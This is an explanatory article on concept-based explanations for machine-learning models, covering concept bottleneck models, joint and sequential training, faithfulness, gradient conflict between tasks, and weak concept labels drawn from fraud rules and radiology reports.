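# Explaining models through concepts learned from weak labels and multitask training

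## What is a concept-based explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A concept-based explanation gives the reasons for a machine-learning model's decision in terms that people in the field already use, such as "bone spur" in radiology or "suspicious payment" in fraud prevention. The more common kind lists the model's raw inputs and scores each by how much it contributed to the decision.

When a fraud model scores a card payment as risky, an explanation based on input features might list "MCC=7801" first. An MCC, or merchant category code, is a four-digit number that, according to Visa, classifies only the type of business a retailer operates. Code 7801 stands for government-licensed online casinos in the United States, according to the Virginia Department of Accounts' *COV MCC Restriction Table*. A concept-based explanation would instead give "suspicious payment". Both examples come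 from *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the fraud-prevention company Feedzai.

A list of features suits the data scientist who built the model, who knows what each column holds and can check whether the model relies on it too heavily, while a concept is more useful to a fraud analyst. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a model gives each transaction a risk score. The software immediately accepts the safest transactions and rejects the riskiest, and analysts decide on the rest. Given a concept such as "suspicious billing shipping", an analyst knows to check the addresses for a malformed entry or a mismatch between billing and delivery. Fraud analysts helped to draw up the list of concepts, so the wording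 matches how they already review payments.

A concept such as "suspicious payment" is itself a prediction and can be wrong, whereas anyone can check "MCC=7801" against the transaction record. It is also unclear whether concepts help people make better decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, reports two studies with 705 participants. In one, people had to distinguish fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's verdict and 83% when they also saw which of six concepts, such as "time pressure", the model had detected. The last two figures do not differ significantly. The concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. The participants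 were recruited online, so the results are only indirect evidence about professional analysts.

### Concepts, tasks and bottlenecks

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) found that some authors define it as any notion that natural language can describe, and others as a high-level feature that matters to the model's decision. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) lists desirable properties instead of giving a precise definition: different people should attach similar meanings to the concept, its examples should resemble one another, and its presence should be necessary for a correct prediction. Most of this work fits a looser definition, in which a concept is a property that people recognise and name, used as a unit of explanation. This definition rightly leaves out importance to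 the decision, because we still need to find out whether a model relies on a given concept.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, treat a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. The description may not match the variable, and much of the difficulty with concept-based explanations comes from this mismatch.

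A model that uses concepts to explain its decisions performs two tasks. The decision task is to make the main prediction, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. The concept task is to predict which concepts are present in the input. Each payment gets one decision but may have several concepts. For example, a payment from a customer who tried many different cards last week might be labeled both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".

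A concept bottleneck model does the two jobs in sequence. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns the input x into a short list of concept scores and f turns those scores into the decision ŷ. The input can reach the decision only through the scores. In their model of knee x-rays, g scores ten clinical features, among them bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers.

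This structure lets a person intervene by replacing one concept score with another value and running f again. If lowering the score for joint-space narrowing changes the prediction from "severe" to "mild", the original score was a reason for the model's prediction. This does not show that narrowing causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction.

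Multitask learning trains one network on several tasks at once, typically with shared early layers and a separate output layer for each task. What the network learns for one task can help with another, though the tasks can also interfere with each other. Here the tasks are predicting the concepts and predicting the decision, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors.

Weak supervision means training on labels that are easy to produce but may be wrong, missing or too coarse. It is attractive for learning concepts because a payment company routinely records whether a transaction was fraudulent, but seldom records what an analyst found suspicious about it. Belém and colleagues therefore derived concept labels from the business rules that each payment had triggered.

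### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Some explanations are built into the model during training. Others, called post-hoc, come from a method applied to a finished model. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the concepts are used to make the prediction or only to analyse it. Both approaches took their modern form within about three years.

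The best-known post-hoc method is the concept activation vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a paper usually cited by its 2018 publication date. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the internal activations of the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is the vector v for "striped". For each zebra picture the method computes the derivative

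S = ∇h · v,

where h is the network's zebra score as a function of the activations. A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures with a positive S. Since even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose results do not differ reliably from one half. The user never has to retrain the network.

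*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) builds the explanation into the model. In its simplest form, the network's output is a sum of products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present and θᵢ(x) is its weight for that input. The network learns its concepts without labels, so people must work out afterwards what each one means, usually from the training examples that score highest on it. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to the diagonal strokes common in sevens.

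Koh and colleagues named the concepts in advance. They credit forerunners from 2009 in face and animal recognition, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. To adapt a modern network, they give one layer as many units as there are concepts and train each unit to match one labelled concept. This requires a training set with concept labels, but the concepts can then be read reliably from that layer. When they used a linear classifier to read bird attributes from a standard network, the average error was 9.3%, compared with about 3% in the bottleneck models.

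A network can learn concepts during training without using them to make its decision. Koh and colleagues point out that if the concept layer and decision layer sit side by side, both fed by the same shared layers, overwriting a concept score does not change the decision. Belém and colleagues therefore place the concept layer before the decision layer, warning that tasks learned in parallel may produce decisions "decoupled from the explanations".

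Post-hoc methods such as probing face a similar gap. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's internal activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about that property, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that it does not show that the network uses this information to produce its output.

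Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed in a controlled experiment that a probe can recover a concept that doesn't help a model do its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they used only sentence pairs with main verbs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started out random, the probe's accuracy for that design fell to about 61%.

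Work on current language models supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of smaller features and ranked these twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's true-or-false answers. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 10.5% of the answers on average, against 5.9% for an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1.0% for random ones. The features that ranked high only for alignment therefore had some effect, and on held-out statements the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The gap also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language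 Models* (2026) reports directions that were both readable and influential in Llama 3.1 8B, but often readable and only weakly influential in Qwen3 14B.

The remedy is to intervene and measure how the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard version, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, which finds the direction a probe uses, removes it from the activations and measures how far performance drops.

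### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Under American law, creditors who refuse a loan must state their principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring that those reasons reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

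How well people perform with an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with its help because the highlights signal whether the model is right, but they have nothing to do with how the model decided. Similarly, the gain that Bogani and colleagues measured on misclassified emails shows that the concepts were useful, but not whether they were faithful.

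Training on concept labels makes it easy to mistake plausible explanations for faithful ones. The concept task rewards scores that match what an expert would say about the input, which makes the explanations plausible, but it does not ensure that the decision depends on what the concepts mean. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that using concepts to explain their fraud model's decisions does not imply that the network "leverages their meaning". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that models with built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They also expect faithfulness to come in degrees, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs.

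Under the practical definition in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should make someone who has seen it better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. This leaves open which inputs count as similar and how to score the predictions. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures make such choices differently, and can therefore rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

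### Causal and semantic faithfulness

For concepts it helps to split faithfulness in two, as Madsen and colleagues do. Causal faithfulness concerns the variable: the explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the concept variable. Semantic faithfulness concerns the name, which should correctly and fully describe what the variable encodes. (Their formal definition, written with language models in mind, adds conditions on which changes make a fair test and on how much of the output the concepts must account for.)

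Their example is a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose that, according to the explanation, "sports" added two points to some output score, and setting the variable to zero lowers the score by two points, as predicted. The explanation is causally faithful. But suppose the variable is also higher for texts about men. Two match reports that differ only in whether they cover a men's or a women's team would then get different scores, and a reader who trusted the label would not know why. Researchers call such extra information in a concept score "leakage".

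In a bottleneck whose decision layer adds up weighted scores, causal faithfulness follows from the arithmetic, but the concepts may still be misnamed. The usual check on the names is concept accuracy, the share of correct concept predictions on data held back from training. Koh and colleagues caution that a skewed test set can hide a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. For example, if nearly all the sports texts in the test set were about men, a variable that mixed sports with male gender would still score well.

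Conversely, a concept layer that sits beside the decision layer may be correctly named, because it detects suspicious payments well, but have no influence on the decision it supposedly explains. An analyst would then be looking at a real problem with the payment that played no part in the model's score. An incomplete name misleads the analyst differently. If the "suspicious payment" score also encoded the customer's country, for example, the analyst could examine the card, find nothing wrong, and never learn that the country had triggered the alert.

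## How can one network learn concepts and a decision together?

A network can learn both tasks if its layers form a chain, as in a concept bottleneck model. In the fraud model that Belém and colleagues built, numbers describing a payment enter the network, and several hidden layers turn them into an internal representation that serves both tasks. Next comes the concept layer, with one unit for each of 14 fraud concepts. Each unit computes a raw score z, known as a logit, and converts it into a concept score c between 0 and 1:

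c = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Every concept has its own sigmoid because a payment can show several concepts at once. A softmax, the usual output for choosing one class out of many, would make the concepts compete for a total of 1. The decision layer then reads the 14 concept scores and nothing else. For a yes-or-no decision it amounts to

p = sigmoid(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₄c₁₄ + b),

where p is the predicted probability of fraud, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The analyst sees the same concept scores as the explanation. They are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.8 for "suspicious payment" need not mean that the concept is present in 80% of such payments.

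With a decision layer this simple, the weights show how much each concept contributed. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) multiplies each weight by the difference between the concept's predicted probability and its average over the training images. For a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak, the two largest contributions came from the absence of a solid pattern on the belly and on the breast. A decision layer with hidden layers, such as the three-layer one that Koh and colleagues used for knee x-rays, has no single weight per concept, but a user can still change a concept's score and see how the output changes.

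### Chained and parallel designs

Multitask networks more often have parallel heads, with the tasks' output layers side by side. In *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos call this the most widely used arrangement. Balayan and colleagues used it as the baseline for their chained fraud model.

Parallel heads can be more accurate than a chained model because the decision head can use anything the hidden layers extract, including information that no concept describes. When Koh and colleagues trained models to distinguish 200 bird species, the error was 16.2% with parallel heads, 19.9% with a chained model and 17.5% with a network trained without concepts. On knee x-rays, the chained model was slightly better, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.425 for parallel heads on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

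The drawback, as Belém and colleagues warned, is that the decision can be inconsistent with the explanation. With parallel heads, a delivery address that appeared in earlier frauds could lead to a rejection without affecting any concept score. In a chained model, the address can affect the decision only by changing one or more of the 14 scores. This guarantees that the scores matter to the decision, but it also means that training can improve the decisions by encoding information about the address in a score named for something else.

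Another option is to keep the two parts separate and penalise disagreement between them. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos train a neural network alongside a linear model that shares none of its layers. Their loss combines the network's prediction error with the squared difference between the two models' outputs, and the linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. The linear model matched the network more closely than one fitted afterwards, but accuracy fell slightly. However, two models can produce similar outputs in different ways, so a close match is weaker evidence of how the network reaches its decisions than a chain through which every decision must pass.

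### The joint loss

Belém and colleagues train the whole chain on

L = a·L_decision + (1 − a)·L_concept,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Both losses are cross-entropies, which grow as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The weight a sets how much accuracy on one task training will give up for accuracy on the other. At a = 1 the concept labels have no effect, and the concept layer is just a hidden layer with 14 unnamed units. As a approaches 0, the concept scores follow their labels closely, but the decision layer learns slowly because only the decision loss trains it. This may be why some of the fraud models predicted concepts tolerably and fraud very badly. According to Belém and colleagues, those models combined a low learning rate with a heavy weight on the concept task.

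Many papers instead write the loss as L_decision + λ·L_concept, which is equivalent if λ = (1 − a)/a. Equal weights correspond to λ = 1. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds, or a ≈ 0.99, but their formula adds up the losses of 112 concepts, so together these weigh about as much as one average concept loss with λ = 1. Interpreting λ therefore requires knowing whether the concept losses were summed or averaged.

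The concept loss can also account for missing or uncertain labels. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) averages the loss over only the labels that exist. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) weights each bird label by how sure the annotator was, from 0 for a guess to 1 for "definitely" with a reason.

### When the two losses disagree

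The conflict between the tasks is easiest to see with one concept and one payment. Let e be 1 if the concept is truly present and 0 if not, let y be 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment, and let p = sigmoid(wc + b). Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit z.

For the decision loss, the chain rule gives a product of three rates. The loss changes with wc + b at the rate p − y, wc + b changes with c at the rate w, and c changes with z at the rate c(1 − c). For the concept loss, the factors cancel and leave c − e. Together:

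∂L/∂z = a(p − y)·w·c(1 − c) + (1 − a)(c − e).

Balayan and colleagues give the general version, in which the gradient at the concept layer is the sum of a decision part and a concept part. Training lowers z when this sum is positive and raises it when the sum is negative.

Now suppose a fraudulent payment (y = 1) lacks the concept (e = 0), and the network gives the concept a score of c = 0.2, which is close to the label. If w = 4 and b = −2, then wc + b = −1.2 and p ≈ 0.23, so the model would miss the fraud. Before weighting, the decision term is (0.23 − 1) × 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ −0.49 and the concept term is 0.2. With a = 0.5 the gradient is about −0.15, so training raises the score even though the concept is absent. The two terms balance when 0.49a = 0.2(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.29. Training lowers the score, as it should when the concept is absent, only if a is below that value.

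If this payment were the only training example, with w and b fixed, the score would settle at 0.5 for a = 0.5 and at about 0.86 for a = 0.9. In the second case, the model would give a high score to an absent concept because that score helps it detect the fraud. In practice, thousands of other payments also affect the score, and training can adjust the decision layer's weights.

For a concept that counts towards fraud, the two terms push the score the same way when e = y. They conflict on frauds that lack the concept and on legitimate payments that have it. A concept that always agreed with the decision would cause no conflict, but an analyst would learn nothing from it beyond the decision.

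The size of the decision term depends on p − y, the error in the prediction made from all the concepts together. If another concept on the list accounts for the fraud, p is already high and the term does little to distort this one. The risk of distortion is greatest when the list leaves out something the decision needs. The term is also smaller when w is small, or when the score c is near 0 or 1, which makes c(1 − c) close to zero.

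The decision term can help when the label e = 0 is a mistake, because raising the score corrects the error. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give this as one reason not to train on concept labels alone, since enforcing noisy labels too strictly can build annotation errors into the concepts. But the gradient is the same whether the label is right or wrong, so the weight a cannot separate the two cases.

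Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also show how severe the distortion can be. They trained networks on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes with ten concepts, such as "red" and "circle", and reduced λ from 1 to 0.01. Accuracy on the decision task stayed almost perfect, while agreement between the concept scores and the true concepts fell to chance. The scores still carried the information needed for the decision, but they no longer represented the named concepts. To detect this problem, they connected the concept layer of one trained model to the decision layer of another, which should work only if both models use the scores in the same way. For birds, with λ = 1 and full concept labels, the swap reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point. Joint training therefore does not always corrupt the concepts, but it can do so even when decision accuracy is high.

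Koh and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same problem. When they trained an x-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its severity predictions slightly worse.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training the two halves of the chain separately removes the conflict. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a concept bottleneck model:

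- **Independent:** the concept predictor learns from concept labels, and the decision layer learns from the true concepts. The two meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** the concept predictor learns first. The decision layer then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn at once from the weighted loss.

In independent training, the decision layer learns from perfect concepts but later receives imperfect ones. Sequential training avoids this mismatch, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains, but the decision loss still doesn't affect the concept predictor. Joint training lets the decision loss change the concepts.

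In the 2020 experiments, the results depended on the data. On x-rays, sequential and joint training both had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for a network without concepts. On birds, joint training was clearly better than the other two. The results probably differ because radiologists use the x-ray concepts to assign the severity grade, so those concepts leave out little that affects it. The 112 bird attributes may not be enough to separate 200 species, in which case the decision loss would alter the concept scores more.

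Later studies repeated the comparison on CUB, the same collection of bird photographs. They include *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the percentage of birds each model identified correctly. The studies used different image networks and training procedures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

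| Study | Independent | Sequential | Joint | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 76.0 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou | 76.0 | 76.3 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Galliamov and colleagues | 63.9 | – | 70.8 | 91.9 |
| Ramachandram (112 concepts) | – | 69.7 | 82.8 | – |

Joint training does better in every row, by 4 to 13 points. The gap to a network without concepts varies much more. It is about 2 points in the 2020 study and 21 in the study by Galliamov and colleagues, so a bottleneck can lower performance far more than it did in the early results.

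Galliamov and colleagues also tested models with a hard bottleneck, which passes only a yes or no for each concept to the decision layer. The models in their row of the table have a soft bottleneck, which passes probabilities. With hard bottlenecks, joint training scored 65.0% and independent training 64.4%, so nearly all of the advantage disappeared. Average concept accuracy was 95.6% in all four combinations of bottleneck and training. Joint training had apparently put extra information about the species into the exact values of the probabilities, rather than making the model better at recognising the attributes.

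Ramachandram reaches a similar conclusion with a different measurement. With all 312 attributes in the data, joint training identified 89.0% of birds correctly and sequential training 77.1%. But the joint model's concept probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the sequential model. The sequential model was also slightly better at ranking images by whether a concept was present. Randomly scrambling half of the concepts ruined the sequential model's accuracy but hardly affected the joint model's. The comparison is flawed because the sequential model's concept predictor trained for only 10 epochs (passes through the data), while the joint model trained for 100. The shorter training could explain part of the sequential model's lower accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain why its concept predictions were better.

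At least one study, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), found an exception. A strictly sequential model with 16 bird concepts reached 72.1%, while an ordinary joint model with 16 concepts reached 65.8%. The sequential model also had nested decision heads that read progressively longer lists of concepts, so the order of training may not explain the difference.

The ranking changes again when people correct the concepts. On x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that independent training gave the lowest error after they replaced all ten predicted concepts with true values, because its decision layer had been trained on true values. Park adds this advantage to joint training with an extra loss that trains the decision layer on both true and predicted concepts.

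Choosing what to pass to the decision layer involves a similar compromise. In their main joint model for birds, Koh and colleagues used the unbounded logits z. Using the scores c instead raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4% but made corrections more effective. A user can set a score to 0 or 1, but there is no obvious logit to enter for "definitely present".

### When sharing layers helps

Concept labels can improve the decision because they train the shared layers to extract useful features from the input. The parallel-heads model for birds had no bottleneck, yet it beat the same kind of network trained without concepts, so the labels themselves must have helped. On x-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched a network trained on all of it without concepts.

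Learning concepts can also make the shared layers rely less on accidental patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The network without concepts got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. In training, the background predicted the species, but it was much less useful for predicting an attribute such as a black wing, which occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds.

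A formula from the same paper indicates when to expect a benefit. It covers a simple case in which concepts and target both depend linearly on the input, with random noise. For an independently trained bottleneck with plenty of data, the avoidable error, as a fraction of that of a model without concepts, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input features, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the noise in the concepts and in the target. With a tenth as many concepts as features and concept noise a tenth of the target noise, the bound is 0.18, an improvement of more than five times. If the two noise levels are equal it is 0.55, and with ten times as much noise in the concepts it is 0.92. The formula assumes that the concepts capture everything relevant and that their errors are random, which rules often violate, but it suggests that a short list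 of cleanly labelled concepts helps more than a long list of noisy ones.

### Detecting and reducing interference

Tasks interfere when a training step that improves one makes the other worse. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the tasks' gradients in the shared layers. *PiKE* (2025) defines a conflict as a negative inner product between one task's gradient and the gradient of the total loss, so a training step on the total loss may increase that task's loss. It reports that conflicts are common in vision and in small language models but rare when training large language models.

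The conflict is worth measuring before trying to fix it. *TRINITY* (2026), which trains a model on three tasks to find highlights in videos, reports that the tasks' gradients opposed each other early in training and were almost unrelated afterwards. A method for aligning the gradients smoothed the early fluctuations and otherwise changed little.

When the two tasks conflict, the simplest remedy is to change the weights on their losses. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes two automatic methods. Uncertainty weighting gives less weight to tasks with noisier data, and GradNorm evens out the size of the tasks' gradients. Neither is obviously suited to weak concept labels. If the labels are noisy, uncertainty weighting could reduce the concept weight, giving the decision loss more influence over the scores.

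When two gradients conflict, a method called PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds what remains (*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, 2026). *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves that a small enough step in the resulting direction lowers both losses, provided the conflicting gradients are not exact opposites. The paper also notes that PCGrad is biased by the relative size of the gradients.

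PCGrad could not have resolved the fraud example above. With one payment and one concept, both losses affect the shared layers only through z, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad removes the opposing parts, which leaves no update, so the score does not change. With many payments and concepts in a batch, some directions usually help both tasks. Even then, lowering both losses does not ensure that a concept score reflects only the concept it is named after. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from fields such as driving and physics simulation, so their value for concept models is uncertain.

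Coop-CBM, the model that Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou propose, instead adds an auxiliary head that predicts the decision directly from the last shared layer, in parallel with the concepts. The loss on this head can train the shared layers for the decision without going through the concept scores, while the final decision still comes from the concepts alone. Training minimises the sum of the concept loss, the auxiliary loss and the final decision loss.

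Coop-CBM identified 83.6% of birds, compared with 80.1% for ordinary joint training and 82.3% for a network without concepts. The auxiliary head seems to help when the concept labels are sparse or coarse. In *Overcoming Interpretability and Accuracy Trade-off in Medical Imaging*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report 84.0% for coop-CBM on images of skin disease, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary bottleneck and 83.4% for a network without concepts.

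The auxiliary head had little effect on the concepts. Concept accuracy on birds was 93.9%, against 93.2% for joint training and 96.6% for independent training. Adding a penalty raised it to 97.3%. The penalty makes the last shared layer represent images more similarly when they share a concept and less similarly when they differ on it. It also raised the concept accuracy of ordinary joint training to 96.4%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the penalty, not the auxiliary head.

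Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez instead use extra heads to make a private code between the concept layer and any one head less useful. They attach five decision heads to the same concept layer and randomly hide a fifth of the concept scores from each, so a code has to work for all five heads with different scores missing. On the synthetic pictures with a low concept weight, a version of this method that also discouraged reliance on unreliable concepts roughly doubled accuracy after swapping. On birds with full concept labels, where there was little to repair, extra heads did not improve the swap test results.

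The remaining remedies limit when, or how strongly, the decision loss affects the concepts. Ramachandram trains the concepts alone for ten epochs, then trains everything jointly with a learning rate ten times lower for the concept part than for the decision layer. Without the lower rate, the part of the network that separates bird from background stopped working as the decision layer learned shortcuts. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* trains jointly first, then freezes the concepts and refits the decision layer. Refitting adapts the decision layer to the final concept scores but cannot remove anything the decision loss has already put into them.

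A stop-gradient is a more selective tool that blocks a loss from changing a chosen part of the network. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses one with a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the decision worse. The penalty can't directly change the concept predictor, but the ordinary decision loss still trains that predictor. If the decision loss were also blocked, the concept predictor would learn only from the concept labels, as in sequential training.

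## Where can concept labels come from when experts have labelled few examples?

All of these training methods need concept labels, and few organisations have many of them. Organisations collect decision labels through ordinary business, but Belém and colleagues point out that any notes analysts leave about their reasons tend to be unstructured and hard to process automatically. Labelling past cases by hand is slow because every case needs a separate judgement for each concept. With 14 fraud concepts, 10,000 payments require 140,000 judgements. Belém and colleagues had fraud labels for about 6 million payments but expert concept labels for only about 1,300.

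Expert concept labels are also scarce in medicine. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, note that labels from radiologists are expensive, slow to obtain and difficult to scale. Researchers therefore use weak labels, which they can produce in bulk from rules, old records or a small set of expert examples.

### Inaccurate, incomplete and coarse labels

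Labels can be inaccurate. For example, a fraud rule might mark a customer as suspicious for trying several cards when the first few had expired.

Incomplete labels leave some answers out, and it is risky to treat a missing answer as a "no". If a radiology report never mentions the heart, for example, the heart may still be an abnormal size.

A label is too coarse if it describes a whole group, image or document but not each part of it. The bird labels that Koh and colleagues used are coarse because all training photographs of one species share the same attributes, even if the wing isn't visible in some of them. A network could therefore recognise the species first and predict the attributes from it, whereas a bottleneck is supposed to predict the attributes first. Their x-ray labels, by contrast, describe each knee separately.

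Even a correct label for an image or a passage of text does not show which part contains the concept. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* adds outlines of the relevant regions to the image labels. With outlines for only 5% of the training images, its model reached 83% to 100% (depending on the dataset) of the grounding score it achieved with outlines for all of them.

### Labels from rules and records

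Distant supervision derives labels from an existing source, such as a database or a rule system. Someone maps the entries in that source to the concepts, experts check the mapping, and a program applies it to every example. For the fraud model, the experts work on the mapping from business rules to concepts, so their work does not grow with the number of payments.

Distant supervision, which labels examples using an existing database, can produce wrong labels because a record can be true without applying to the example. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for producing training labels with rules, includes a task to find sentences in news articles that present two people as married. A database can supply a list of married couples, but many sentences mention both spouses without saying that they are married. With distant supervision alone, only about 10% of the pairs identified as spouses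 were correct.

Radiology reports are a richer source because a radiologist wrote each one about a particular image. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, used them to label 224,316 chest x-rays from Stanford Hospital for 14 observations. Most of these are findings such as "lung opacity", though the list also includes a diagnosis, pneumonia. Their program works in three stages:

1. **Find mentions.** The program searches the report's summary for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled for each observation.
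2. **Classify each mention.** Grammatical rules mark it as positive, negative or uncertain. The order of the rules matters. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains the words "exclude pneumothorax", which would normally mean that there is no collapsed lung, so the program checks for some expressions of uncertainty before it checks for negation.
3. **Combine the mentions.** One positive mention makes the observation positive. Otherwise one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. If the summary never mentions the observation, the label stays blank.

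On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled, the program's average F1 score was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for detecting negation and 0.77 for detecting uncertainty. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

Uncertain labels are common. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8% of the labels were uncertain and only 6.8% were positive. The best way to handle uncertain labels varied by condition. Of the methods compared, counting them as positive worked best for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and worst for consolidation. These differences are uncertain because the validation set had only 200 studies.

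A program that extracts findings from reports perfectly would still produce many wrong image labels. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of human labels for 500 x-ray studies. One radiologist labelled the studies from the report summaries alone, and five others labelled them from the images alone, by majority vote. The average F1 between the two sets across eight medical conditions was 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how the comparison treated uncertain labels.

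Some of the disagreement came from the labelling instructions. Radiologists reading reports marked only the most specific condition, so when a report mentioned edema (fluid in the lungs), they left the broader label "lung opacity" blank. Other differences came from the purpose of the reports. In intensive care, where patients have many x-rays in a row, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Conversely, a radiologist who writes "decreased pulmonary edema" is comparing the image with an earlier one, and the remaining edema may be too slight to identify from the new image alone. These errors are systematic, so collecting more reports would not average them out.

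*CheXbert* (2020) addresses errors in reading the text by training a language model on labels from the rule-based program and then on a smaller set from radiologists. Jain and colleagues address differences between the report and the image by training a language model to predict, from the report, what an image model detects in the x-ray. Their model's average F1 against the image labels was 0.14 higher than the rule-based program's.

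Rafferty and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model with concept labels taken from radiology reports. They used a radiologist's phrase lists to label 40,083 x-rays for 11 concepts. The phrase "hilar mass", for example, yields both "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum". Their model predicted six diagnostic labels better than an image network trained without concepts, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.68. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) But the diagnostic labels came from the same reports, so this result doesn't show how well the model agrees with radiologists who look at the images.

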